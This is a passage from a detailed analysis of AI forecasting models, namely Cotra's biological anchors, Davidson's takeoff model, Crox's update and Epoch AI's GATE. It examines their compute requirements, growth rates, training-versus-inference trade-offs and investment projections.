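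Cotra's model included RL from the beginning. Her main example of a long-horizon training run was a population of agents that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds for several subjective years per episode, while RL trains them to earn higher rewards. When rewards are rare, the horizon length H is large, and training requires proportionally more compute.

Modern RL on reasoning appears to need a lot of compute by this measure. Suppose a model writes a 10,000-token solution to a mathematics problem and is graded once, at the end. A person would need a little over half an hour to read the solution, which puts the problem in the medium-horizon range. If all the model's training data were like this, training would take about 2,000 times as much compute as next-word prediction.

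Developers avoided most of that extra compute by pretraining first. The effective horizon, H, is an average over all the data a model learns from, and RL has supplied few of the data points. Even for Grok 4, where RL apparently used as much compute as pretraining, RL only doubled the average compute per data point. The effective horizon was therefore a couple of seconds, near the bottom of the short-horizon range.

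Cotra had described this possibility. Several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for nearly all the computation needed for training, and that other skills would then need little extra training. She noted that OpenAI's program for the game Dota beat humans with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts around 20 minutes. She also came close to describing reasoning models when she suggested that developers could train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain the steps together to reach a difficult decision, and then train the model to imitate the result.

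On this evidence, a 20% weight on the short-horizon anchor looks too low. The evidence covers only models' current abilities, though, and work that lasts for months may need much more RL. In Cotra's calculations, the average horizon depends heavily on how the training data is divided between timescales. She assumed that a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder to the next, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering that share from 80% to 20% raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years. If Ord is right that RL scales poorly, moving even slightly towards longer tasks could require much more compute.

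### Running a smaller model for longer

Inference is a bigger problem for the model, because a developer in it can't train a smaller network and run it for longer. The anchors that use brain speed fix F at 10^16, so the compute requirement is always for one training run of a network that runs at about the brain's speed. Cotra pointed out that researchers can choose how often a network runs each second, but she assumed human speed when she worked out its size.

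This assumption strongly affects the compute estimate because network size enters the formula twice. A network 1,000 times smaller needs 1,000 times less compute per second of experience and about 250 times less experience, so it takes about 250,000 times less compute to train. If running the smaller network 1,000 times longer on each problem fully made up for its size, the medium-horizon requirement would fall from 3×10^34 to about 10^29 FLOP.

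The available evidence suggests a smaller saving. Trade-off estimates that predate reasoning models imply that the longer running time would replace only a factor of 100 in training compute, lowering the requirement to 3×10^32. Cotra projects that effective compute will grow about 2.6-fold a year after 2025 until the limits take effect, so a hundredfold saving brings the date forward by nearly five years. Estimates of o3's compute-equivalent gain range from 200 to 26,000, which correspond to between five and ten years of growth at the same rate.

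Because Cotra's formula fixes the model's size at brain scale, it also has the odd property that a more efficient way to train models can make the forecast later. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little data. Their result, known as Chinchilla, let developers get better models from the same compute. In Cotra's formula, its main effect is to increase the data the model needs, which moves the forecast date later. A forecaster who started from a level of performance would have moved the date earlier.

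### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra moved her personal median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and gave a 15% probability that it would arrive by 2030.

Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would suffice. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most machine-learning research, because the resulting AIs could then speed up the development of better ones. Programming also seemed easier to learn with short horizons, since there is a lot of code to train on and the code itself shows much of the reasoning behind it.

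The lower bar also changed her view of H. The main argument for long horizons had been that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a human, and that training for this ability would need long episodes. She had seen little evidence that such training was becoming possible with little compute, but she now thought that the first transformative models might not need the ability at all. Two years before o1, she gave significant weight to a new anchor in which developers scale up a language model to roughly brain size and fine-tune it with far less RL data.

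Cotra also revised her projections. She had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, which equals about two and a half years of growth at 2.6-fold a year. She also accepted that AI's commercial success would increase spending on research and that AI would speed up the research itself. Tom Davidson later built both effects into an extension of the model. These changes pointed to an earlier date, but language models had found fewer commercial uses than she expected, which pointed to a later one.

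### How much of the error came from growth rates

In his February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander audited the forecast. He used John Crox's comparison of the growth rates assumed by Cotra and Davidson with figures from Epoch AI for 2020 to 2025 and projections for the next few years.

| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
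| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

(The 2.8 is the assumed total divided by the assumed algorithmic gain.) Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute, but left out the increasing length of training runs. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 on a logarithmic scale. That share falls to about 60% if physical compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for frontier language models.

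Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. She relied mostly on a study by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress than this because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model. This discount explains roughly 30% of the error on algorithms, and the choice of study explains the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the simple improvements.

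GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3×10^34. If effective compute grows at a constant 3.6-fold a year, it reaches that level by 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it does so by 2031. Crox got almost the same answer, 2030, when he put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model. Cotra's median is later than 2041 because she assumed that growth would slow after 2025 and that spending and algorithms would approach limits.

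Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress also need correcting. If algorithms improved threefold a year, by 2026 they would have reached the 1,000-fold gain she allowed for the medium-horizon anchor. If algorithmic progress had stopped there, physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year would not meet the requirement until about 2034.

The anchors are harder to judge than the growth rates, which Epoch AI has measured, because nobody can measure the compute requirement until someone meets it. Astral Codex Ten argues that the anchors hardly mattered, since the low and high ones cancel out and the medium-horizon anchor alone gives nearly the same date. This shows only that the weighted average was close to its middle value, which could itself be wrong. With Cotra's original growth rates, a requirement of about 3×10^29 FLOP, between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, would also have produced a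 date of 2030. An error in the anchors could therefore in principle explain as much as the error in growth.

Frontier training has already passed the median of the lifetime anchor, the lowest anchor. With algorithms improving threefold a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, ten times that median. Economic growth has since come nowhere near ten times its usual rate, which was Cotra's standard for a transformative model. This counts against the lifetime anchor, but not decisively, because she gave it a long tail of higher values.

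Alexander also considers the short-horizon anchor ruled out, because METR's measurements show that AIs can already do most tasks that take humans seconds, and they are still not AGI. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures how long a task takes humans, while Cotra's horizon is how often a brain-sized network receives a training signal. A network trained with a short horizon in Cotra's sense might still carry out long projects. The short-horizon anchor requires 10^31 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, around 80 times more than Grok 4's run. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a developer would reach that in 2027, the medium-horizon requirement in late 2030, the long-horizon one in 2034 and evolution's in 2037. Growth this fast makes the choice of anchor matter much less, since the evolution anchor is reached only ten years after the short-horizon one despite requiring ten orders of magnitude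 more compute.

Some critics had noticed the weakness in the growth rates. nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, mainly the continuing fall in hardware prices, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms only in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had used fixed values for the growth rates, which made the forecast overconfident. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that superforecasters (forecasters with good track records) in a tournament on existential risk gave substantially different figures from Cotra's for hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency. A model that treated these rates as uncertain would have given dates around 2030 a higher probability than Cotra's 8%.

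### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in late 2021. He argued that the brain's computation reflects the design that evolution happened to find, while engineers work differently and can use insights that natural selection cannot. The compute they need therefore depends on what they know at the time. The brain's figure doesn't limit how efficient an AI can be, and engineers can't work out from it how to build one. In the same way, nobody in 1900 could have predicted when the first aeroplane would fly from the energy a bird uses in flight.

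He also objected to treating algorithmic progress as a smooth multiplier. Alexander quotes Yudkowsky's proposed test in *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten review of the dispute. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers should be able to reproduce any 2021 result with techniques from before deep learning and 50 times the compute. Yudkowsky thought this absurd and expected AI to come from paradigm changes that no efficiency trend would capture. In his dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy replies that the model doesn't imply this and insists that it fits the past well.

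The finding that efficiency improves faster on harder tasks partly supports him. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2019 for matching AlexNet. For a task that the old techniques could not do at any affordable scale, the multiplier would be far larger, or might not exist. Forecasters face the same difficulty when they try to express o3's reasoning as a multiple of pretraining compute.

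Yudkowsky's expectation of a new paradigm has fared less well. Alexander argued in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held, and that the change that came with reasoning models in 2024 was too small to be the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. He thought it was probably also too small to matter much in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude. That is reasonable if o3's gain was equivalent to 200 times as much pretraining, but a gain of 26,000 times would cover more than a third of the orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's forecast was too late. He had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would find better ones sooner, but so far the existing methods have instead improved faster than Cotra expected.

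Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended the method while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* treats it as a way to limit the range of plausible dates. Training one enormous network is a brute-force route to transformative AI. If that route would work by some date, cleverer routes can only bring the date forward, so the argument holds even if engineers don't copy the brain. This answers Yudkowsky's main point, provided that the anchors are high enough for brute force to succeed. However, an arrival in 2030 would not count against the method, so the bound offers little help in choosing between 2030 and 2045.

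## Davidson's takeoff model and the split between training and running AI

Cotra's 2020 forecast has one threshold, the compute for a single very large training run, and AI has little effect until a developer reaches it. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, takes the training requirement from her anchors but also models the period before a developer meets it. During that period, weaker AIs take over part of the world's work, including some AI research, so progress speeds up as developers approach the threshold. Davidson also counts the compute needed to run AIs after training and lets it vary, whereas Cotra fixed it.

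### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson asks how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can perform practically all of these tasks as well as a human professional. A task counts as automatable only if organisations would find it profitable to adapt their work to the AI and could do so within a year.

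The effective FLOP gap is the ratio between two training requirements, both at 2020 algorithmic efficiency:

gap = FLOP to train AGI / FLOP to train AI that can perform 20% of tasks

Davidson's best guess is 10^36 / 10^32, or 10,000. He got the 10^36 by multiplying Cotra's median requirement by ten, because AGI is a higher bar than transformative AI.

The evidence for the size of the gap is thin, and Davidson considers anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, for a factor of about 100,000. Comparisons of human brain sizes and IQ scores suggest a factor of only about 100. If the easier tasks need training signals every few seconds and the hardest need one a month, the factor is more than 100,000.

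In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of the draft argued that several of these figures are lower bounds, so Davidson should have relied on the highest instead of choosing a value near the middle. The reviewer also thought that progress within one skill, such as Go, is weak evidence of how much harder the hardest job is than the easiest.

As compute grows from the lower requirement to the higher one, AI can do more and more tasks. With a gap of 10,000, the requirement in the model's code is about 4×10^30 FLOP for the easiest 5% of tasks, 10^32 for 20%, 5×10^33 for half and 10^36 for all of them. The code derives the whole curve from the gap, so a change to the hardest tasks also affects the easiest. A forecaster might raise the requirement for the hardest tasks by a factor of 1,000, perhaps because they need a lot of RL, and leave the 20% requirement alone. The requirement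 for the easiest 5% would then fall by a factor of 12, even though nothing about those tasks has changed.

### How AI labour speeds up research

Davidson calls algorithmic efficiency "software". Since effective compute is a product, the growth rates of its factors add up (if they are continuous rates):

g(effective compute) = g(spending) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(software)

The length of takeoff is the gap divided by annual growth in effective compute, both in orders of magnitude. Davidson expects investment to jump once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up". Effective compute in the largest training run would then grow about fivefold a year, slowing to about 2.5-fold once the run can't use a larger share of the world's AI chips. At the average rate, a 10,000-fold gap would take eight years to cross. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Epoch AI later measured, it would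 take less than four.

This simple calculation leaves out any help from AI. To include it, Davidson models research as a production process. From past data he estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending makes software 1.25 doublings better, and hardware about five doublings better per dollar. AI workers add to the research effort, but only on the tasks they can do. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions, one each for hardware research, software research, and goods and services. Without capital, each has roughly this form:

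output = [x × (A/x)^ρ + (1 − x) × (L/(1 − x))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here x is the share of tasks that AI has taken over, A is the number of AI workers, L is the number of humans, and ρ sets how well plentiful work on one task makes up for scarce work on another. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which means that work on one task is a rather poor substitute for work on another.

Suppose AI can do half of all research tasks. The humans move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as many human workers. With one AI worker per human, output doubles. With ten it rises 4.6-fold, and with 100 it rises 6.6-fold. Even an unlimited number of AI workers would raise it only eightfold, because humans still have to do the other half.

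Davidson adds a second bottleneck that remains after full automation, which is the equipment needed for research and production. He guesses that unlimited AGIs without extra equipment would speed up hardware research only about 100-fold and raise GDP about sixfold. In software research, the equivalent of equipment is compute for experiments, so the same chips are needed to train models, run AI workers and test those workers' ideas.

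When Davidson simulated human investment in more detail, takeoff without AI assistance took 12 years instead of eight, and AI assistance shortened it to five. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying parameters, using Cotra's distribution for the training requirement. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's model, and the median takeoff lasted three years. A tenth of the takeoffs took less than ten months, and another tenth took more than 12 years.

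The model treats better algorithms as a fixed multiplier on compute. The reviewer doubted this because transformers, the design behind current language models, gained more from extra compute than the older networks they replaced. If their advantage kept growing at the rate measured in small models, it would be about 150 times larger at 10^36 FLOP than at 10^24. The reviewer also said, before OpenAI released o1, that a new way of getting models to reason step by step might bring AGI within a few years, and that a measure of algorithmic efficiency would not capture it.

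### Trading training compute for runtime compute

In Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can perform a task once a training run is large enough, but it can automate the task only when there is also enough runtime compute to replace all the people who do it. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model from Epoch AI, also tracks training, inference and a widening set of tasks.

Each task therefore has a training requirement, T\*, and a runtime requirement, R\*, in FLOP per second for each worker. A developer can partly make up for a training run that is too small by letting the model think for longer, for instance by generating many answers and submitting the best. Written as a power law, the trade-off is

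R = R\* × (T\*/T)^k, for T between T\*/M and T\*

Here T is the training compute the developer can afford, and R is the runtime compute each worker needs. The exponent k sets how much extra runtime compute makes up for a smaller training run. M limits this substitution, since a model trained with less than T\*/M cannot do the task with any amount of runtime compute. Above T\*, each worker needs only R\*.

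Davidson's examples imply different values of the exponent k. In one, 100 times as much thinking makes up for a training run 10 times too small, so k is 2. In another, it makes up for a run 100 times too small, so k is 1. Ord cites estimates from before reasoning models that put k at 1.5. Davidson thinks using more thinking to make up for less training could reduce the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, and possibly more. The reviewer's theoretical analysis also gave a limit of about 1,000.

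The reviewer read a draft with the trade-off switched off and called for it to be switched on, because the results were very sensitive to it and developers would almost certainly use it. In the published version, Davidson reports that including the trade-off brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

The gain is large because a developer able to train AGI would have far more runtime compute than it needed. Suppose that the training run lasts 10^7 seconds, just under four months, and that the developer then uses the same chips to run copies:

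workers = T\* / (run time × R\*) = 10^36 / (10^7 × 10^16) = 10^13

This gives Davidson's figure of ten trillion AGIs, compared with tens of thousands of people working on software for leading AI systems. The calculation assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training and for running AI equally. A training run 100 times smaller would use 100 times fewer chips, and at k = 2 each worker would need 10,000 times as much runtime compute, but the developer could still run ten million workers.

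### Dividing a fixed stock of chips

Current developers have no such surplus. Suppose a lab has a million chips, each delivering 5×10^14 FLOP per second. Its current model uses 10^13 FLOP to produce a token, and an AI worker produces ten tokens a second, so each chip can run five workers. The lab divides its chips between running these workers and training its next model for 10^7 seconds.

| Share of chips used for training | Size of training run | Workers | Workers at 10 times the inference | Workers at 100 times the inference |
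|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 5 million | 500,000 | 50,000 |
| 60% | 3×10^27 FLOP | 2 million | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 90% | 4.5×10^27 FLOP | 500,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |

If each AI worker needs ten times as much inference, a lab that was running two million workers could run only 500,000, even if it stopped training altogether and moved all its chips to inference.

Stopping training would also be short-sighted if the lab is still below the training requirement, because a larger run reduces the compute needed to run each later worker. If the lab uses the same share of its chips, s, to train each model, the number of workers is proportional to (1 − s) × s^k. That number is highest when s = k/(k + 1), which is half of the chips at k = 1 and two-thirds at k = 2. The more compute it takes to make up for a small training run with longer reasoning, the larger the share of chips a lab should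 use for training.

Below the requirement, the number of workers also grows faster than the stock of chips, because more chips both train a better model and run more copies of it. Doubling the stock multiplies the number of workers by 2^(1 + k), or about 5.7 at k = 1.5.

### Reasoning models make AI workers available earlier but scarcer

Reasoning models let developers make this trade on a large scale. Suppose the same lab, which can run two million AI workers with the ordinary amount of compute per worker, wants to automate a job that requires 100 times its current training compute. Its effective compute for both training and inference grows 10.7-fold a year, and k is 1.5.

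| Years from now | Workers without the trade-off | Workers with the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0 | 750,000 |
| 2 | 230 million | 230 million |

The trade-off brings the capability forward by two years, but at first each AI worker needs 1,000 times the usual inference, so the lab can run very few of them. Without the trade-off, the lab would go from no AI workers to 230 million in a single step. Takeoff therefore begins sooner with reasoning models but takes longer, measured from the first AI that can do the job to a very large workforce.

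Scarcity also weakens the effect on research. Suppose the lab assigns 200,000 AI workers, a tenth of its two million, to work with 2,000 human researchers, and AI can do half of the research tasks. By the production function above, output is 6.6 times what the humans would produce alone. If each AI worker needs ten times as much inference, the lab can assign only 20,000 to research, and output is 4.6 times the human-only level. If each needs 100 times as much, the lab can assign 2,000, and output is twice the human-only level. A hundredfold rise in inference per worker thus cuts the research speed-up to less than a third of its original size, but the AI can still accelerate progress noticeably.

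This early help also brings full automation closer. Davidson found that, for a given AGI requirement, slower takeoffs go with earlier AGI, because weaker systems have more time to contribute. Reasoning that uses a lot of compute has the same effect if the first AI workers do research that speeds up later progress. If labs instead use them to serve customers, takeoff is still slow, but full automation comes no sooner.

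Davidson's measure of takeoff may not show the slowdown, because its start and end points both require enough copies of the AI to replace the humans. If a shortage of copies delays automation of the first 20% of tasks more than it delays the last ones, measured takeoff gets shorter, even though useful AI arrived more gradually. Reasoning models make it more important to track separately when AI can first perform a task.

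Price can delay automation even when there are enough chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that renting as much compute as the human brain uses costs about $10 an hour. Davidson therefore expected AI to be cheaper than a human as soon as it could do a job. AI that used ten times as much inference compute would cost $100 an hour, and 100 times as much would cost $1,000 an hour, more than most professionals earn. In a footnote, Davidson allows for AI that is very expensive to run at first, and says it would then make more sense to track when automation becomes profitable.

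Multiples of that size are realistic. Across the major providers' models, Epoch AI finds that halving the error rate on a benchmark typically makes a model two to six times slower. If cost rises in proportion to running time, cutting the error rate from 40% to 5%, which is three halvings, makes a model 8 to 216 times as expensive to run. This compares different models, though, and developers also find ways to reach the same accuracy with less reasoning, as OpenAI did with o3.

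Because RL makes additional tokens more useful, it lowers the exponent k and may raise M. For a training run 100 times too small, lowering k from 2 to 1 reduces the extra inference each worker needs from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. A forecaster who fixed k in 2023 would therefore have overestimated the scarcity. But RL also requires suitable tasks and environments, and Davidson lists data and environments among the inputs his model leaves out. If tasks and environments take a long time to build, takeoff could be slower than compute alone implies.

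### Crox's report card

John Crox updated Davidson's model in early 2025, a few months after o1 was released. His scenarios gave dates for full automation from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030. The earliest of these dates has almost passed without full automation. The default date in the interactive version of the model is 2040. Epoch AI's faster growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, Crox's much lower estimate of the training requirement alone moved it to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. The growth rates therefore don't fully explain the 2030 date, although Astral Codex Ten attributes it to them.

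| Parameter | Davidson | Crox |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | 10^36 FLOP | 2×10^32 FLOP |
| Gap between AI that can do 1% of tasks and AI that can do all of them | 10^6 | 10^6, with a range from 3×10^4 to 10^8 |
| Doublings of software efficiency per doubling of research | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Delay between developing an AI and using it | None | Should be added |

Crox derived the training requirement from what existing AIs could do. He estimated that systems such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks (range 1% to 10%), and that their training was equivalent to about 10^27 FLOP at 2022 efficiency. On Davidson's curve, an AI that can do all the tasks needs about 200,000 times as much training compute as one that can do 2.5% of them, which gives 2×10^32 FLOP.

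This is better grounded than an estimate from the brain, but the 2.5% is mostly judgment. Crox relied partly on RE-Bench, METR's test of research engineering, in which the best models of late 2024 matched human experts who had about four hours. The humans did better with more time, and real research takes much longer than four hours. Moving the percentage from 1% to 10% changes the requirement by a factor of about ten, but that is only roughly a year of growth.

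Crox kept Davidson's estimate of the returns to software research, which Epoch AI's later work supported. He doubted that AI would get through the early tasks as quickly as Davidson's curve implies, but found that a smoother curve made little difference. He also suggested tracking uplift, or how much AI speeds up research, instead of the share of tasks it can automate. In Davidson's model, new chips take a year to enter production, but a better algorithm improves the leading AI immediately. Crox thought the lack of delay for algorithms probably made the model's takeoff too fast.

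He didn't examine RL and longer reasoning in depth. He expected something like his fastest scenario if they raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year. The catch-up argument implies that RL could not sustain that rate for long.

His lower training requirement also makes the split between training and running more important, because a developer that needs fewer chips to train AGI has fewer to run it on. If training takes 2×10^32 FLOP instead of 10^36, and each AGI still needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the developer can run two billion AGIs instead of ten trillion. If it stops training at a hundredth of the requirement and makes up the difference with longer reasoning, it can run only about 20,000 at k = 1.5.

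That last figure may be too low, since a lower training requirement could also mean a smaller network. When developers scale a model and its data together, the compute needed to run the model grows with the square root of its training compute. Each worker would then need about one-seventieth as much compute, and the developer could run 1.4 million. Davidson found that runtime compute was rarely a bottleneck, but this result depended on a training requirement so high that any developer who met it would have a vast number of chips.

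## GATE, Epoch AI's economic model of automation

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, calculates how much an economy should invest, given what automation will eventually be worth. Davidson's model instead assumes that investment jumps once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. GATE's three modules form a loop in which investment pays for compute and research, compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, which leaves more to invest.

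### From investment to effective compute

GATE tracks one world stock of effective compute:

C = Q × S

Q is the number of operations that the world's AI chips can perform in a year, and S is software efficiency, set to 1 at the start of 2025. Software research improves every chip already installed, while hardware research improves only new ones. Both follow the same rule:

growth rate of efficiency = θ × efficiency^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ

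Here λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up progress, φ sets how much harder progress becomes as efficiency rises, and θ fits the rule to current growth. Growth also slows as efficiency nears a ceiling, by default 100,000 times the 2025 level for hardware and 10,000 times for software.

GATE assumes that software efficiency initially grows 70% a year, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Epoch AI deliberately chose a low figure because progress towards automating every task is probably slower than progress on narrow benchmarks. Cotra applied the same kind of discount and underestimated algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI estimates at threefold a year from 2020 to 2025.

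The chip stock loses 30% of its capacity a year, and rapid expansion is expensive. If x is the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal price by

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

In GATE, increasing the stock of chips by half in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price per chip, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price.

### The automation curve

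The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on a capability measure X, expressed in effective training FLOP:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × log(X / X_start) / log(X_full / X_start)

Below X_start, the share stays at 10%, which Epoch chose to match current world spending on compute. At X_full, AI can do every task people are paid to do, including physical ones.

The default for X_full is 10^36.5 FLOP (about 3×10^36), which Epoch took from Cotra's biological anchors. This is about three times Davidson's requirement for AGI, 10^36 FLOP, which is based on the same source. Cotra assumed 2020 algorithms, while GATE counts FLOP at 2025 efficiency, and the documentation contains no mention of a conversion. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year in between, converting the figure would lower it about 240-fold.

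GATE sets X_start using the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5×10^25 FLOP) to X_full. By default, automation rises over the last 55% of that distance, which puts X_start at about 4×10^30 FLOP. Each further tenfold increase in capability then automates another 15% of tasks.

### Output when tasks depend on one another

With the default settings, world output Y is

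Y = A × E^0.65 × K^0.35

K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, A is a constant, and E is effective labour, which combines the work done on all tasks:

E = (∫ N_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.65

N_i is the number of workers on task i, which includes AI workers only if the task is automatable. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which the use of one task falls relative to another when its relative cost rises by 1%. Here it is 1/(1 − ρ), or about 0.61. Any value below 1 makes tasks complements, as they are in Davidson's model.

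In GATE, if AI can do half of all tasks and AI workers are unlimited, displaced humans move to the other half, and output roughly triples if capital stays fixed. At 90% automation, output rises about 45-fold. Most of the gain therefore comes late, when human workers are concentrated on very few tasks. If users instead assume that displaced workers never find other work, output only doubles at 50% automation and rises tenfold at 90%.

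### Dividing compute between training and inference

*GATE* replaces companies, wages and prices with an imaginary planner who makes every decision for the benefit of a typical household, a common simplification in economics. Each year the planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides the world's effective compute between training and inference. A computer searches for the sequence of choices that gives the household the most satisfaction from consumption over its lifetime, with later consumption discounted by 5% a year.

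GATE assumes that training compute accumulates in a single run that never ends. This is unrealistic, but when compute grows exponentially, the most recent additions make up most of the total. The run includes every kind of training, so a FLOP of RL counts the same as a FLOP of pretraining. GATE could include the shift to RL without changes, but it could not represent the unusually high returns that RL gave at first.

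In GATE, compute spent on training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and the benefit lasts because the trained model can be copied any number of times. Compute spent on inference provides more AI workers in the year it is spent. While AI can do few tasks, adding workers to those tasks raises output little because the other tasks hold production back, which favours training. Once AI can do every task, more training has no value and its share of compute drops to zero.

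The planner can also shift compute on a scale that no developer can. At the start of 2025, GATE has 10^28 FLOP a year available for running AI, which is 200 times the compute of the largest training run. The planner could make the largest run about 100 times bigger by moving half of that compute to training for a year, without buying more chips.

### How inference raises capability

This division suggests that training makes AI workers abler and inference only makes them more numerous. In GATE, however, inference also raises capability, up to a fixed limit:

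X = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is accumulated training compute, ι is the largest useful increase in inference per worker (100,000-fold by default), and m is the trade-off exponent, written k in Davidson's model (2 by default). With these defaults, longer reasoning makes a model as capable as one trained with 316 times as much compute.

| Share of tasks | Training FLOP with ordinary inference | Training FLOP with maximum inference |
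|---|---|---|
| 10%, where the rise begins | 4×10^30 | 10^28 |
| 20% | 2×10^31 | 5×10^28 |
| 50% | 2×10^33 | 5×10^30 |
| 80% | 2×10^35 | 5×10^32 |
| 100% | 3×10^36 | 10^34 |

If effective training compute grew 10.7-fold a year from the start of 2025, the share of tasks automated would begin to rise in spring 2027 and reach 100% in early 2033. Without the extra inference, full automation would come in mid-2035.

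Because ι and m never change, the factor is 316 in every year of a simulation. Capability therefore grows only as fast as training compute, and the model cannot represent a discovery that makes reasoning more productive. Epoch took both values from estimates made in 2023, before reasoning models, which suggested that any one technique could shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and inference.

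Extra inference also makes each worker more expensive. The compute needed per worker on task i is

R_i = max(1, X_i / C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP a year

where X_i is the capability the task requires and i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. For a task in the middle of the range, an AI worker needs at least 3×10^19 FLOP a year, which takes about $30 worth of chips at 2025 prices. If the training run is ten times too small, the same worker needs $3,000 worth of chips. At the limit, 316 times too small, it needs about $3 million worth. The planner can often do better by waiting for a larger training run.

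If RL makes reasoning productive enough to lower m from 2 to 1, maximum inference would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. Full automation would then need a run of 3×10^31 FLOP instead of 10^34 and, at 10.7-fold annual growth, would arrive about two and a half years sooner. When the run is ten times too small, the worker on the mid-range task would need $300 worth of chips instead of $3,000.

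Alternatively, the useful amount of inference, ι, might keep growing. If it rose tenfold a year with m at 2, capability would grow about 34-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold, and AI could do every task by mid-2030. But the hardest tasks it could do would need ever more inference per worker, so few AI workers could do them at first. The growth in ι would also have to last five years, much longer than the catch-up in RL compute could last.

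### What GATE predicts

According to the post announcing *GATE*, investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the post was published. Most of this spending comes before AI produces much, because the model's planner foresees the value of full automation. Even with modest returns to research, the world has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During the roughly decade-long automation period, the economy grows 6% to 60% a year, compared with 3% recently.

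Epoch recommends GATE for studying how automation might unfold. It considers the exact numbers much less reliable and does not present these results as its forecasts. Ege Erdil, GATE's first author, personally expects automation to take several decades. The model leaves out shortages of training data, which would delay automation, and progress in technologies other than AI, which would add to growth. It also assumes AI can replace people in physical jobs without robots.

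The training runs may also be impossible to carry out. *GATE* cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. Even if software efficiency reached GATE's ceiling, the run for full automation would take 10^30 physical FLOP, which is within that range.

The numerical solution can also fail. Epoch AI later described GATE as having more than forty parameters and add-ons that can make the simulation especially unstable. Epoch AI's report on its 2025 activities still listed matching the model to real-world data as future work.

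### Actual investment in 2025 and 2026

GATE's default settings put 20% of world output into AI immediately, which Epoch AI called unrealistic. A later Epoch AI essay gives the model's optimal investment for 2025 as $25 trillion.

Actual spending was far lower. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle made just over $400 billion in capital investments in 2025 (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026, *Financing the AI Buildout*), about a sixtieth of GATE's figure. The comparison is rough because these companies also invest in things other than AI and other companies invest in AI too, but neither could account for a gap of that size. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in US data centers from 2025 through 2032, less than half of what GATE's planner would spend in 2025 alone.

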